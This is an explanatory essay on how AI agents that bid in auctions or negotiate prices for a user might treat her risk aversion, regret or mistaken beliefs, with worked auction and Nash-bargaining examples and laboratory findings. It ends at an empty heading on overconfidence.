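# How AI agents that bid and negotiate for a user should handle the user's biased attitude to risk

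## What it means for an agent to act on a user's attitude to risk

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal on someone's behalf with little supervision, and people are starting to let them bid in auctions, buy supplies and haggle over prices. The person or firm an agent works for is its user, and the company that builds or runs it is the provider. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of such agents, gives two reasons for wanting one. Some people want to improve on decisions they would make badly themselves. Others will accept decisions of similar or even lower quality if they take far less effort. The difference matters when the user's attitude to risk looks mistaken. A user who wants better decisions may want the agent to overrule her fears, while a user who only wants to save effort may expect it to bid as she would have.

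Suppose a user asks her agent to buy a vintage guitar in a first-price auction, where each bidder submits one sealed bid and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. She values the guitar at $1,000, and she adds, "I would hate to lose it." The agent has to trade a better chance of winning against a lower price, and her remark seems to bear on that trade, but it could mean several things. She may have understated the value, and would on reflection pay $1,300. She may value the guitar at exactly $1,000 but prefer a probable small gain to an even chance of a large one. She may dread reading the results and finding that the guitar went for $700. Or she may think that many collectors want it, when only one other person does.

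Any of these would push her own bid up, and her six words are consistent with all of them. Shahidi and colleagues attribute gaps of this kind both to users being unable to fully state what they want and to agents misreading what users do state. They expect agents to misread users less as AI models improve, but users may still struggle to say what they want. A more capable agent would still have to work out what this user meant.

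### Attitudes to risk

A risk attitude is how a person trades a higher average result against a more certain one. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, while the mediocre one is certain to seat them. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. They agree on the odds and on how good each dinner would be, so their choices differ only because of their attitudes to risk.

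Expected value, the usual measure of the average, is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. So does a toss that pays $1,000,010 on heads and costs $1,000,001 on tails. Clatterbuck and colleagues use this pair of bets to show how much expected value leaves out, since almost nobody would regard the two as equally good. A person who did would be risk-neutral. In an auction, the equivalent of expected value is expected profit, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the user's value and the price paid. The risk-neutral bid maximizes expected profit.

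Expected utility replaces each amount of money with its utility, a number for how much that amount matters to the person. If every extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, the graph of utility against money gets flatter as the amount grows. The square root is a simple example, giving $36 a utility of 6 and $100 a utility of 10. For someone with this curve, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she would rather have a sure $36, although the gamble is worth $50 on average.

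The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that the person values as much as the gamble. For an 80% chance of $100, the same person's expected utility is 8, which is the utility of $64, so her certainty equivalent is $64. The gamble's expected value is $80, so she would give up as much as $16 in expected value to avoid the uncertainty.

Risk aversion is the willingness to give up some average gain for more certainty, and most people show it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment by the economists Holt and Laury in which participants chose between pairs of small lotteries. In one pair, the safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10, with equal chances of each amount. Choosing the safer lottery meant giving up about 18 cents on average. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants made risk-averse choices overall, 13% to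 29% were risk-neutral, and the rest were risk-seeking.

People tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, which a bending curve does not fully account for. This is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students how much they would have to stand to win before they accepted an even chance of losing a given sum. The median student wanted a possible gain of $101 to risk $50, and $202 to risk $100. Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on what the person compares it with. The user bidding for the guitar has never owned it, so failing to win it is a loss only if she already thinks of it as hers. Her choice of the word "lose" is a hint that she might.

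The same experiment showed that people do not treat probabilities at face value. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value, but a 95% chance of $100 at only $78. This is probability weighting. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it with a formula that turns a stated probability p of a gain into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

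The formula gives a 5% chance a weight of about 0.13, a 50% chance a weight of 0.42 and a 95% chance a weight of 0.79. A person who weighs chances this way overpays for long shots and for turning a near-certainty into a certainty. The pattern reverses for losses. The students would pay more than the average loss to escape a small chance of losing, but would gamble to avoid an almost certain loss.

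The sample was tiny and the students earned a flat fee whatever they chose, though Tversky and Kahneman cite other work in which real stakes made little difference. Two of their results count against storing a user's risk attitude as a single number. When a student valued the same gamble in two sessions some days apart, the answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. They also found no general trait of risk aversion. A student's caution about likely gains barely predicted their caution about likely losses, and students who were more cautious than others about likely gains had a weak tendency to gamble more on likely losses.

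### Regret and wrong estimates

Regret depends not only on what a person gets, like the attitudes described so far, but also on what she could have got. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, proposed that people will give up money to avoid discovering that another choice would have served them better. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a similar theory the same year. In both theories, how good an outcome feels depends on the results of both the chosen option and the rejected one.

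Filiz and Ozbay (2006), in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, illustrate two kinds of regret with a bidder who values an object at $1,000 and bids $900. If she wins and learns that the next bid was $50, she feels winner regret because she could have paid $51. If she loses to a bid of $901, she feels loser regret because she could have bought the object for $902 and still come out $98 ahead. A bidder has a reason to bid less if she anticipates winner regret and more if she anticipates loser regret.

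A bidder can feel this kind of regret only if she learns the winning bid, because otherwise she cannot know that she missed a bargain. Filiz and Ozbay varied what bidders expected to learn, and bids were significantly higher among those who knew they would see the winning bid if they lost. The finding may be fragile, though. *Does anticipated regret really matter?*, a later experiment with four auction protocols and a large sample, found no systematic effect of feedback on bids. An agent's builder should allow for fear of regret in a particular user but should not assume that every user has it.

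People also get the facts wrong. A miscalibrated belief is a probability estimate that does not match how often the event happens. The best-known errors of this kind are forms of overconfidence. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguishes overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself against other people, and being too sure that one's estimates are accurate. These need not occur together. On difficult tasks people tend to overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse.

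*Subjective Probabilities in Games* (Armantier and Treich, 2009) found that subjects in first-price auctions underestimated their chance of winning and bid too much. When the experimenters showed them how accurate their predictions had been, the subjects predicted better and overbid significantly less. The guitar buyer who imagines a crowd of collectors is also underestimating their chance of winning.

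### Tastes and beliefs

Kate's preference for a safe dinner is a taste, because it concerns what she wants, while the imagined crowd of collectors is a belief about what will happen. A belief can be checked against the world, so a user who learns that she has only one rival should change her mind. No fact of that kind could show that Kate is wrong to like a sure table. Anyone who wants to call her caution a bias needs a different sort of argument, such as that Kate would disown it on reflection.

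A bid does not show which side of this distinction the user is on, even though the distinction is easy to define. Suppose that the user values the guitar at $1,000 and that the other bidder is equally likely to bid any amount from $0 to $1,000. A bid of b dollars then wins with probability b/1000, and expected profit, (1000 − b) × b/1000, is highest at b = $500, which is the risk-neutral bid. The four readings of her remark can be compared by how they affect this bid.

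If the guitar is really worth $1,333 to her, the same calculation gives a bid of $667. If it is worth $1,000 and her utility is the square root of her profit, the best bid satisfies 2 × (1000 − b) = b, which also gives $667. The same equation holds if she is risk-neutral about money but losing at a price she would have been willing to pay hurts as much as losing the profit she missed. It also holds if she has no fear of risk or regret but wrongly believes that she faces two such rivals, and so thinks her chance of winning is (b/1000)². An agent that studied her past bids would see $667 in all four cases.

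Part of this overlap is general. In *Regret in auctions*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2006) showed that, for a standard form of risk aversion that includes the square-root curve, a risk-neutral bidder with the right sensitivity to regret can make any bid that a risk-averse bidder would make. Economists have also struggled to explain why people in laboratory first-price auctions repeatedly bid above the risk-neutral prediction. When Filiz and Ozbay reviewed the proposed explanations, including risk aversion and the joy of winning, they found no consensus.

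Some attitudes to risk are also hard to classify as either tastes or beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman's students saw the exact odds on a screen, so a student who valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 was not misinformed about the odds. She may have enjoyed the long shot, or she may have been unable to feel the difference between 5% and 13%. Clatterbuck and colleagues concede that it can be hard to distinguish a real attitude to risk from an error in reasoning about probabilities.

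### Auctions and bargaining

How much this matters depends on the rules of the sale. In a second-price auction, the bids are again sealed and the highest bidder wins, but she pays the second-highest bid. A user who knows what the item is worth to her should bid exactly that amount. Bidding higher could only add wins at prices above her value, and bidding lower could only lose her wins at prices below it. Her fear of risk and her guess about the rivals therefore don't affect what she should bid. Neither does regret, because a winner could not have won for less, and a loser could have won only at a price she would not have wanted to pay. If the guitar were sold this way, her bid would stay at $1,000 under three of the four readings and change only under the reading that she values the guitar more highly.

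Firms often buy through reverse auctions, in which suppliers compete to sell and the lowest bid wins. In a sealed first-price reverse auction, the winner is paid what it bid. A contractor whose costs are $80,000 might bid $95,000, hoping to make $15,000. A contractor who fears losing the job bids closer to cost, which means bidding lower, whereas the same fear leads bidders in an ordinary first-price auction to bid higher. An agent may bid for a supplier or choose among bids for the buyer.

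Unlike bidders in a sealed-bid auction, two sides that bargain can keep making offers, but holding out may end the talks. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept. If a car's seller will take no less than $8,000 and a buyer will pay no more than $10,000, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they bargain over where it falls. Suppose the seller offers the car at $9,400. Accepting gives the buyer a certain gain of $600. Countering with a final offer of $9,000 would gain $1,000 if the seller agrees, but there is a 30% chance that the seller walks away, so the average gain is $700. A risk-neutral buyer counters, whereas a buyer with the square-root curve accepts the $9,400. Both buyers have the same reservation price, so an agent that knows only that price can't tell whether its user would prefer to accept or counter.

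### What the agent can do

An agent that suspects its user's attitude to risk is biased can carry out the attitude, ask about it, correct for it, or refuse to act on it. If the agent carries it out, it bids or bargains in line with the attitude, which for the guitar means bidding $667, whichever of the four readings is true. If it asks, it checks with the user before acting, and may tell her a relevant fact, such as that there is only one other bidder, and ask whether she still wants to go this high. Her answer may show whether the attitude comes from a wrong belief or a taste, but asking takes some of the attention she hoped to save by using an agent. If it corrects for the attitude, it acts as the user would without the supposed bias, and so bids $500. If it refuses, it declines the task, or the part of it that goes past some limit, and leaves the user to act for herself.

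Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but does not have to help him do it. They also describe three positions, taken from the philosopher Thoma, on whose risk attitude should govern when one party decides for another. On the deferential view, the decision-maker adopts the client's attitude as far as possible. On the required view, an outside standard sets the attitude, which might be strict risk neutrality or, in some cases, special caution. On the permissive view, the decision-maker may use any reasonable attitude, including their own. An agent built on the deferential view would mostly act on the user's attitude, while one built on the required view would correct that attitude whenever it departed from the standard.

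Which view applies may depend on the kind of agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a proxy, which stands in for its user and should copy her attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool, whose developers set or limit the tool's attitude to risk so that it gets good results. A bidding agent resembles both. It acts in the user's name and with her money, as a proxy would, but she may have chosen it because it bids better than she does. When she says she would hate to lose the guitar, and the agent calculates that $500 is the better bid, it has to decide whether to carry out her wish, ask her about it, correct it or refuse.

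## How risk aversion, regret and wrong beliefs change an auction bid

An agent that knows why its user wants to bid high can work out what the high bid costs her and what she gets in return. Suppose she values a camera lens at $80 and has two rivals for it in a first-price auction. Each rival's value for the lens is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and each bids two-thirds of that value, so their bids range evenly from $0 to $66.67. A risk-neutral bidder facing these rivals also does best by bidding two-thirds of her value, so if all three are risk-neutral and bid this way, none of them can gain by changing. Economists call this the risk-neutral equilibrium, and they call bidding above it overbidding. *A Direct Test of Risk Aversion and Regret* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok, 2009) used the same set-up in the laboratory.

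A bid of b dollars beats one rival with probability b/66.67 and both with probability (b/66.67)². The user's expected profit is therefore

(80 − b) × (b/66.67)²

A higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit from each win. Expected profit is highest when 2 × (80 − b) = b, which gives a risk-neutral bid of $53.33. That bid wins 64% of the time and earns $26.67 with each win, for an expected profit of $17.07. A bid of $60 wins 81% of the time but earns only $20 with each win, for an expected profit of $16.20. Bidding the extra $6.67 therefore lowers her expected profit by 87 cents, or about 5%.

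The economist Glenn Harrison argued in 1989 that laboratory subjects overbid because it costs them so little. Filiz and Ozbay cite several economists who found theoretical problems with his argument. It may have another problem: bidding $6.67 below the risk-neutral bid would cost only 73 cents, so the low cost of mistakes can't explain why people bid too high rather than too low.

### Three routes to a $60 bid

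Suppose first that the user is risk-averse, and that a profit of x dollars gives her a utility of x^r. If r is 1 she is risk-neutral, and the smaller r is, the more she will give up for certainty. (The square-root curve has r = 1/2.) She now wants the highest value of (80 − b)^r × (b/66.67)², and the balance shifts to 2 × (80 − b) = r × b. If v stands for her value, her best bid is

b = 2v / (2 + r)

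With r = 2/3, she bids $60. She values the $60 bid as much as a sure $14.58, and the $53.33 bid as much as a sure $13.65. An agent that lowered her bid to $53.33 would raise her average profit by 87 cents but leave her 93 cents worse off by her own valuation.

A user who is risk-neutral about money can reach the same bid through loser regret. Suppose that when she loses at a price she would have paid, each dollar of profit she missed hurts as much as losing α dollars. If α is 0.5 and the lens sells for $62, she has missed $18, and the regret is as bad as losing $9. A slightly higher bid would turn some of these painful losses into wins, so an extra win is worth (1 + α) × (80 − b) to her instead of 80 − b. Her best bid becomes

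b = v × (2 + 2α) / (3 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, her bid is three-quarters of her value, or $60. Raising it from $53.33 cuts her expected missed profit from $7.11 to $3.16. She feels 50 cents of regret for each dollar missed, so the higher bid spares her $1.98 of expected regret and lowers her expected profit by 87 cents.

The last user does not fear risk or regret, but she thinks she has three rivals when she has two. She believes that a bid of b wins with probability (b/66.67)³, so she solves 3 × (80 − b) = b, which again gives $60. She expects to win 73% of the time but actually wins 81%. She gives up 87 cents of expected profit for nothing she wants, and she would lower her bid if she knew the facts.

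An agent could not tell this misinformed user from the risk-averse one by watching them bid against two rivals, however many bids it saw. Raising the risk-averse user's formula, (80 − b)^(2/3) × (b/66.67)², to the power 3/2 gives the misinformed user's formula, (80 − b) × (b/66.67)³, so the two users rank all possible bids in the same order. To tell them apart, the agent would have to see them bid against different numbers of rivals, or change something else about the sale.

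Some wrong beliefs leave the bid unchanged. If the user correctly counts two rivals but thinks they bid as high as $90, she will think that $53.33 wins only 35% of the time. It is still her best bid, because the mistake lowers her estimated chance of winning by the same proportion for every bid she might consider. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok prove in their theory of regret that the top of the rivals' range doesn't affect the best bid as long as it lies above that bid. A user bids more when she believes that a slightly higher bid would improve her odds by a larger percentage, as it would against more rivals. A user who says "I'll never win this" may therefore be too pessimistic without bidding too much.

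### Telling the three users apart

Suppose that one bid applies to many similar lots, that rivals bid anew on each lot, and that the user receives the average profit. As the number of lots grows, the average becomes more certain, so the risk-averse user faces less risk. With ten lots, her best bid falls to about $54. The regretful user still expects the same regret from each lot, and the misinformed user still miscounts her rivals in each, so both keep bidding $60.

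Keeping the winning price secret from losers should lower only the regretful user's bid. This prediction assumes that secrecy makes her care less about what she missed, because in the equations of Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok, a bidder whose sensitivity to regret is fixed expects the same regret whether or not she will see the price. The $53.33 bid in the table below assumes that secrecy makes her stop caring altogether.

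Telling the user that she has two rivals, finally, changes only the misinformed bid.

| Change to the sale | Risk-averse user | Regretful user | Misinformed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| User earns the average of very many lots | $53.33 | $60 | $60 |
| Losers never learn the winning price | $60 | $53.33 | $60 |
| Agent states the true number of rivals | $60 | $60 | $53.33 |
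| Second-price rules | $80 | $80 | $80 |

The three users would also set different prices for a simple lottery. In an experiment by the economists Isaac and James, subjects named the lowest price at which they would sell a 50% chance of $4. The risk-averse user would ask for $1.41 and the misinformed user for $2. The regretful user would ask for $2.40, because she would hate to sell a ticket that went on to win. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok reanalyzed the results and found that the subjects who looked most risk-averse in auctions tended to look risk-seeking when they sold the lottery. We would expect this pattern from regretful subjects, whereas subjects with a stable aversion to risk would look risk-averse in both tasks.

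Under second-price rules, all three users should bid their value of $80. If the rivals also bid their full values, the user wins 64% of the time and pays $53.33 on average when she wins. Her expected profit is $17.07, the same as the risk-neutral bid earns under first-price rules. Her agent doesn't have to diagnose her attitude to risk to choose this bid.

People often fail to bid this way. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016) note that experiments with second-price auctions repeatedly find more overbidding than underbidding. They suggest that bidders overestimate how much a higher bid improves their odds or underestimate what it could cost them. If the user told her agent to bid $90, the extra wins would cost her 87 cents on average, as much as the $60 bid costs her in a first-price auction. But risk aversion, regret or a miscount of rivals could not justify the $90 bid in a second-price auction.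 Unless the lens is worth more to her than she said, the agent therefore has more reason to question this bid than the $60 bid in a first-price auction.

### Experiments on regret

Filiz and Ozbay tested for regret with 96 students at New York University, in groups of four. Each student wrote down a bid for each of ten possible values between $0 and $100, and a random draw decided which one counted. The auction took place only once, so nobody could react to regret from an earlier round.

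With four bidders, the risk-neutral bid is 75% of value. Among students who would learn only whether they had won, the slope of bids against values was .79. It was .77 among those who would see the second-highest bid if they won, and .87 among those who would see the winning bid if they lost. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students who imagined losing and seeing the winning bid rated their expected regret at 6.19 on average, while those who imagined winning and seeing the second-highest bid rated theirs at 2.69. So they seem to have expected much more regret from missing a bargain than from overpaying.

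A slope of .87 corresponds to an α of 1.23. A user with that much loser regret would bid about $65 for the lens and win 96% of the time, giving up nearly $3 of her $17.07.

The experiment could not show whether risk aversion also raised the bids. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok designed theirs to separate the two explanations. Each of 240 Penn State students made 100 bids against two computerized rivals, with values between 50 and 90. The 12 treatments combined three payment rules with four rules about what bidders learned afterwards. Some students earned money from one auction per bid, while others had each bid entered in ten auctions and earned the average. Because ten auctions also teach a bidder more, a third group earned money from one auction but saw the results of nine more.

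Before confirming a bid, every student saw the bid's chance of winning and its expected profit. For example, a student with a value of 80 who entered 65 would see that the bid wins 95% of the time and earns 14.25 on average. So miscounting rivals or misjudging the odds can hardly explain why these students overbid.

Risk aversion predicted the bids no better. In three of the four feedback conditions, students who earned the average of ten auctions bid slightly more than those who earned money from one and watched nine. When only losers learned the rival's bid, for example, the first group bid an average of 76.6% of value and the second 75.8%, although risk aversion predicted that the first group would bid 72.3%. Feedback had a clearer effect. Among the students who watched nine auctions, bids averaged 75.8% of value when only losers saw the winning bid and 67.5% when only winners saw the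 second-highest bid. For an item worth $80 to the bidder, those bids are $60.60 and $54.

The regret theory failed when students saw only one auction per bid, where showing losers the winning price did not raise bids. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok suggest that students who could learn about their rivals only by winning bid high to get that information. The effects persisted elsewhere, even though reacting to regret cost the students money throughout. Of the theory's 12 predictions, nine held at the start of the sessions and ten by the end.

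Students who were paid for one auction per bid earned $10.76, or $11.06 if they also watched nine unpaid auctions. The risk-neutral bid would have earned them $13.67. Students who were paid the average of ten auctions earned $11.41, and the risk-neutral bid would have earned them $12.83. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok describe the shortfalls as 27% and 12%, but those percentages are how much more the $10.76 and $11.41 groups could have earned. Compared with the risk-neutral bid, students earned 19% to 21% less with one paid auction and 11% less with ten.

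High average bids explain only part of this loss. With ten auctions, the average bid was 73% of value, and a student who bid exactly 73% every time would have earned only about 3% less than the maximum. Much of the remaining loss presumably came from bids scattered above and below the average. An agent that consistently applied its user's attitude to risk might recover some of that money without correcting her.

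The evidence that people anticipate regret has since weakened. *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?* (Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček, 2015; the published version of *Does anticipated regret really matter?*) tested 624 students in Prague in four set-ups, one of which copied the New York procedure. In that set-up, the slope was .807 for students who would learn only whether they had won and .812 for those who would also see the winning bid if they lost. Average bids did not differ significantly in the other three set-ups either.

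The original comparison between these two kinds of feedback rested on only 64 students. Each of the two Prague set-ups with four bidders had a 73% to 95% chance, depending on the measure, of detecting the effect if it were as large as it had seemed in New York. The stakes were also higher in Prague, where each unit of experimental money was worth about $1.30 instead of 50 cents. Most of the Prague students were studying economics or business, but Katuščák and colleagues found no systematic effect among students of other subjects.

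The Prague students clearly overbid, even in the simplest set-up, where their only rival was a computer equally likely to bid any number from 0 to 100. A bid of 60, for example, had a 60% chance of winning. The risk-neutral bid was half of the student's value, but the students bid about 70% of it.

Katuščák and colleagues also accept that feedback affects people who bid repeatedly. They cite five studies in which it changed bids in later rounds, though most of these found no effect in the first round. It remains uncertain whether people anticipate a regret they have not recently felt. An agent should therefore hesitate to attribute loser regret to someone bidding for the first time, and take it more seriously in a user who has lost many auctions and seen the prices. Even that user may bid high out of a habit of raising her bid after each missed bargain, and not because she dreads regret.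 The economist Reinhard Selten and others explain such adjustments this way.

### Experiments on wrong beliefs

Bidders outside the laboratory rarely see their odds of winning on a screen, so wrong beliefs can affect their bids more. Armantier and Treich (2006) examine how much such beliefs matter in *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, an earlier version of their paper on subjective probabilities. They had 80 students bid in pairs and predict how often various bids would win, with $4 for whichever member of the pair came closer. Half of the students then saw their predictions next to the true probabilities.

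Students who did not see the true probabilities earned at a rate of $9.38 per session in the first three auction rounds and $10.25 in the last three. Students who did see them went from $9.00 to $14.06, close to the $14.25 that risk-neutral play would have earned, and had virtually stopped overbidding. When Armantier and Treich accounted for the students' stated beliefs and for differences between students, their estimate of risk aversion fell from 0.6 to 0.2, on a scale where 0 is risk-neutral.

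Reiss and Kirchkamp (2011), in *Out-of-equilibrium bids in first-price auctions*, came to the opposite conclusion. They too studied both bidders' expectations and their bids, and found that the expectations did not cause the out-of-equilibrium bids, because bidders departed from the risk-neutral best reply to what they expected. The overbidding by students in Prague and at Penn State who could see the odds supports this view.

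Together, the experiments suggest that giving bidders accurate odds reduces overbidding but doesn't eliminate it. They don't let us predict how much a particular user's overbidding would fall, but an agent can easily find out by telling her how many rivals she has and how often bids of $53.33 and $60 would win, then seeing how her bid changes.

### When every bidder overbids

Suppose all three bidders for the lens bid three-quarters of their values, because each has the risk aversion or the regret described above. The person with the highest value still wins, since everyone has raised their bids in the same proportion. The highest of three values spread evenly from $0 to $100 is $75 on average, so the expected price rises from $50 to $56.25. The bidders' combined expected profit falls from $25 to $18.75, and the seller gains the $6.25 difference. Agents that corrected all three bids would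 move that amount back from the seller to the buyer without creating new value.

Overbidding reduces a bidder's expected profit by about 5% when only she does it and by 25% when everyone does. If the two rivals bid three-quarters of their values, the user's best bid is still $53.33, but her expected profit falls by $3.58 to $13.48. Bidding $60 herself would reduce it by another 68 cents. She would therefore gain more if her rivals' agents corrected their overbidding than if her own agent corrected hers.

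Correcting only some of the bidders can also give the lens to someone who doesn't value it most. An uncorrected user who values it at $80 bids $60 and beats a corrected rival who values it at $85 but bids $56.67.

Sellers have reason to prefer bidders who fear regret. Filiz and Ozbay show that loser regret raises the seller's expected revenue in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one, where it leaves revenue unchanged. According to Katuščák and colleagues, the increase in slope reported from New York would have roughly the same effect as raising the number of bidders from four to six, and a seller could achieve it for free by promising to publish the winning bid. Their own results cast doubt on whether the promise would work in a one-off sale. Still, a company that earned commission on sale prices and also provided the buyers' agents would lose commission if those agents corrected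 overbidding.

Comparing a user's profits with her rivals' is a poor way to judge the effect of her attitude to risk, because she can earn more than they do and still earn less than she would if she were risk-neutral. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, computed the outcome of a first-price auction between a risk-neutral bidder and a mildly risk-averse one, with values from 0 to 100. The risk-averse bidder earns 16.0 on average and the risk-neutral bidder 15.4, but each would earn 16.6 if both were risk-neutral. Overbidding therefore lowers the risk-averse bidder's average profit by 0.6 and her rival's by 1.2.

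Bichler and colleagues also modelled two firms that compete repeatedly and choose how much risk their bidding agents will take. Both firms care only about expected profit, yet in equilibrium each picks the most risk-seeking setting available, which makes its agent bid lower and leads the rival's agent to bid lower too. At the most extreme setting they report, each firm earns about 18.5 per auction, compared with 16.7 when both agents are risk-neutral. The model is simple and assumes that each agent adapts to the other's setting. If real agents did the same, prices would fall below even the risk-neutral level. A seller could respond by switching to second-price rules.

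## How a user's attitude to risk changes a negotiated price

Second-price auction rules keep a bidder's caution from costing her money, but a negotiation has no such protection. If the other side knows that a user is cautious, the user can end up with a worse price even when the agreed terms involve no risk.

### Nash's solution

Suppose the user and another party can share $100 if they agree how to split it, and both get nothing if they don't. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the split. His solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its utility without a deal.

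Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions, which *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) sets out. The rule never picks a split if another would suit both sides better, and it treats the sides alike if nothing distinguishes them. Its choice stays the same if splits it did not pick become unavailable, or if either side's utility is measured in different units.

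If both sides are risk-neutral, the product is x × (100 − x), where x is the user's share, and she gets $50. Now suppose that her utility is x^(2/3), like that of the risk-averse user who bid $60 for the lens, and that the other side is still risk-neutral. The product becomes

x^(2/3) × (100 − x)

This is largest when 2/3 × (100 − x) = x, so she gets $40. A user with the square-root curve would get only $33.33.

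Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that if one user is more averse than another to every gamble, any opponent does better against the more cautious user. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the theorem and note that it also holds for the main alternative to Nash's solution, which Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975.

The user's attitude to risk affects her share even though the $40 she agrees to is certain. The usual explanation is that holding out for more is a gamble, because the talks might fail. At an even split, she would accept at most a 1.3% chance of losing the deal to gain another dollar, while the other side would accept up to 2.0%, so the other side can press harder. As her share shrinks, she has less to lose and the other side has more. When she gets $40 and the other side gets $60, each would accept at most a 1.6% chance, so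 neither can press harder than the other.

The economist Alvin Roth calls this danger strategic risk. Volij and Winter are not fully convinced by the explanation, because Nash's model includes no chance that the talks will fail.

### When caution does not lower the price

A seller's caution can raise the price if the deal is risky, but it lowers the price when her costs and payment are certain. Suppose a contractor is negotiating a fixed fee for a job that is worth $160 to the customer and will cost her $60. If both are risk-neutral, Nash's bargaining solution gives a fee of $110. If instead her utility from a profit of x dollars is 1 − e^(−x/100), a standard risk-averse utility function that also covers losses, the fee falls to about $104.

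Now suppose the job is equally likely to cost her nothing or $120. A risk-neutral contractor would still get $110, but the cautious one would get about $114.50. She could lose money on the job, so she needs a higher price to prefer it to no deal. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can help a bargainer when an agreement might leave her worse off than no agreement. An agent that assumed caution always weakens its user's position would ask for too little in such cases.

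Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, found a similar effect in the laboratory. Two players negotiated a fixed payment to one of them, and the other kept the rest of a random total. The players who bore the risk obtained a premium for it.

How much a cautious user loses also depends on why she is cautious. Expected utility theory uses one curve to describe both how much a person values each extra dollar and how she feels about gambles. The economist Menahem Yaari's theory separates the two. In it, every dollar matters equally, and a cautious person gives good outcomes less weight than their probabilities warrant. When Volij and Winter applied Nash's solution to two such risk-averse people, the split did not depend on how cautious they were. A user who dislikes uncertainty but values her fiftieth dollar as much as her first would therefore get $50, not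 $40. But Volij and Winter got very different results from a model in which each round of talks might be the last.

Rausser and Simon argue that the link between caution and weak bargaining is fragile even within expected utility theory. They prove that one user can be more cautious than another about almost every gamble and still bargain harder against every opponent. The exceptions must be gambles that involve either a breakdown of the talks or a deal nearly as bad.

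For example, suppose a user needs $40 for a train ticket. Every dollar up to $40 matters equally to her, but she has very little use for more. She could be extremely cautious about gambles in which every prize is above $40, and Nash's solution would still give her $40, more than the $33.33 that the user with the square-root curve gets. An agent therefore needs to know how its user feels about losing the deal, because it can learn little about her bargaining position from her choices between prizes that all meet her needs.

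In these models, each side knows the other's attitude to risk. *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* (Osborne, 1985) drops that assumption. In its model, two people can produce something valuable as soon as they agree how to share it, but each begins by demanding more than half. Each can give in at any moment or wait for the other to give in, and waiting uses up time they could spend producing. In equilibrium, more risk-averse people give in earlier.

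A bargainer's caution does not always help her opponents. A person gains when her potential opponents become more cautious if both bargainers come from the same population, but she loses if they come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. Part of the reason is that each side will wait only if the other is likely enough to give in, and cautious opponents need that likelihood to be higher. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* shows another exception in a model with no hidden information, where the sides take turns making offers and both sides lose from delay. Its closed-form solutions show that risk aversion may increase a bargainer's payoff.

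Laboratory experiments generally support the basic prediction, but the effect is often modest. Dickinson's *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* cites three experiments that Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker published in 1988. Risk aversion hurt bargainers in these experiments, except where an agreement could turn out worse than no deal. At the stakes used, its effect seemed smaller than that of focal points in earlier work. A focal point is an outcome that both sides expect because it stands out, such as an even split. An agent can use this to protect a cautious user by proposing $50 and calling it an even split, which the other side may accept without testing how long she would hold out.

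### Regret over a deal

Regret can also change which offers a user accepts. Suppose she can sell her car today for a guaranteed price or wait for a second buyer, who might pay more or might not turn up. As in an auction, her choice can depend on what she expects to learn afterwards, because selling today protects her from regret only if she will never find out what the second buyer would have done.

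In a negotiation exercise reported in *Avoiding regret in decisions with feedback* (Larrick and Boles, 1995), negotiators who did not expect to find out how a risky alternative would have turned out made more cautious decisions than those who expected to, and were more likely to reach agreement. An agent that promises to tell its user what every rejected alternative would have earned may therefore make her hold out for longer and reject an offer she would otherwise have accepted.

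The doubts about anticipated regret in one-off auctions are reason not to rely too heavily on a single negotiation experiment. People may also misjudge the regret they are trying to avoid. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007), subjects who made reasonably high offers and then unexpectedly failed to get a deal felt less regret than they had predicted. A user who accepts a poor price because she fears she would regret losing the deal may be paying to avoid a feeling that would be milder than she expects. But in the same paper's study of coursework marks, students slightly underpredicted their regret, so an agent can't assume that every such fear is exaggerated.

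### Overconfidence and impasse

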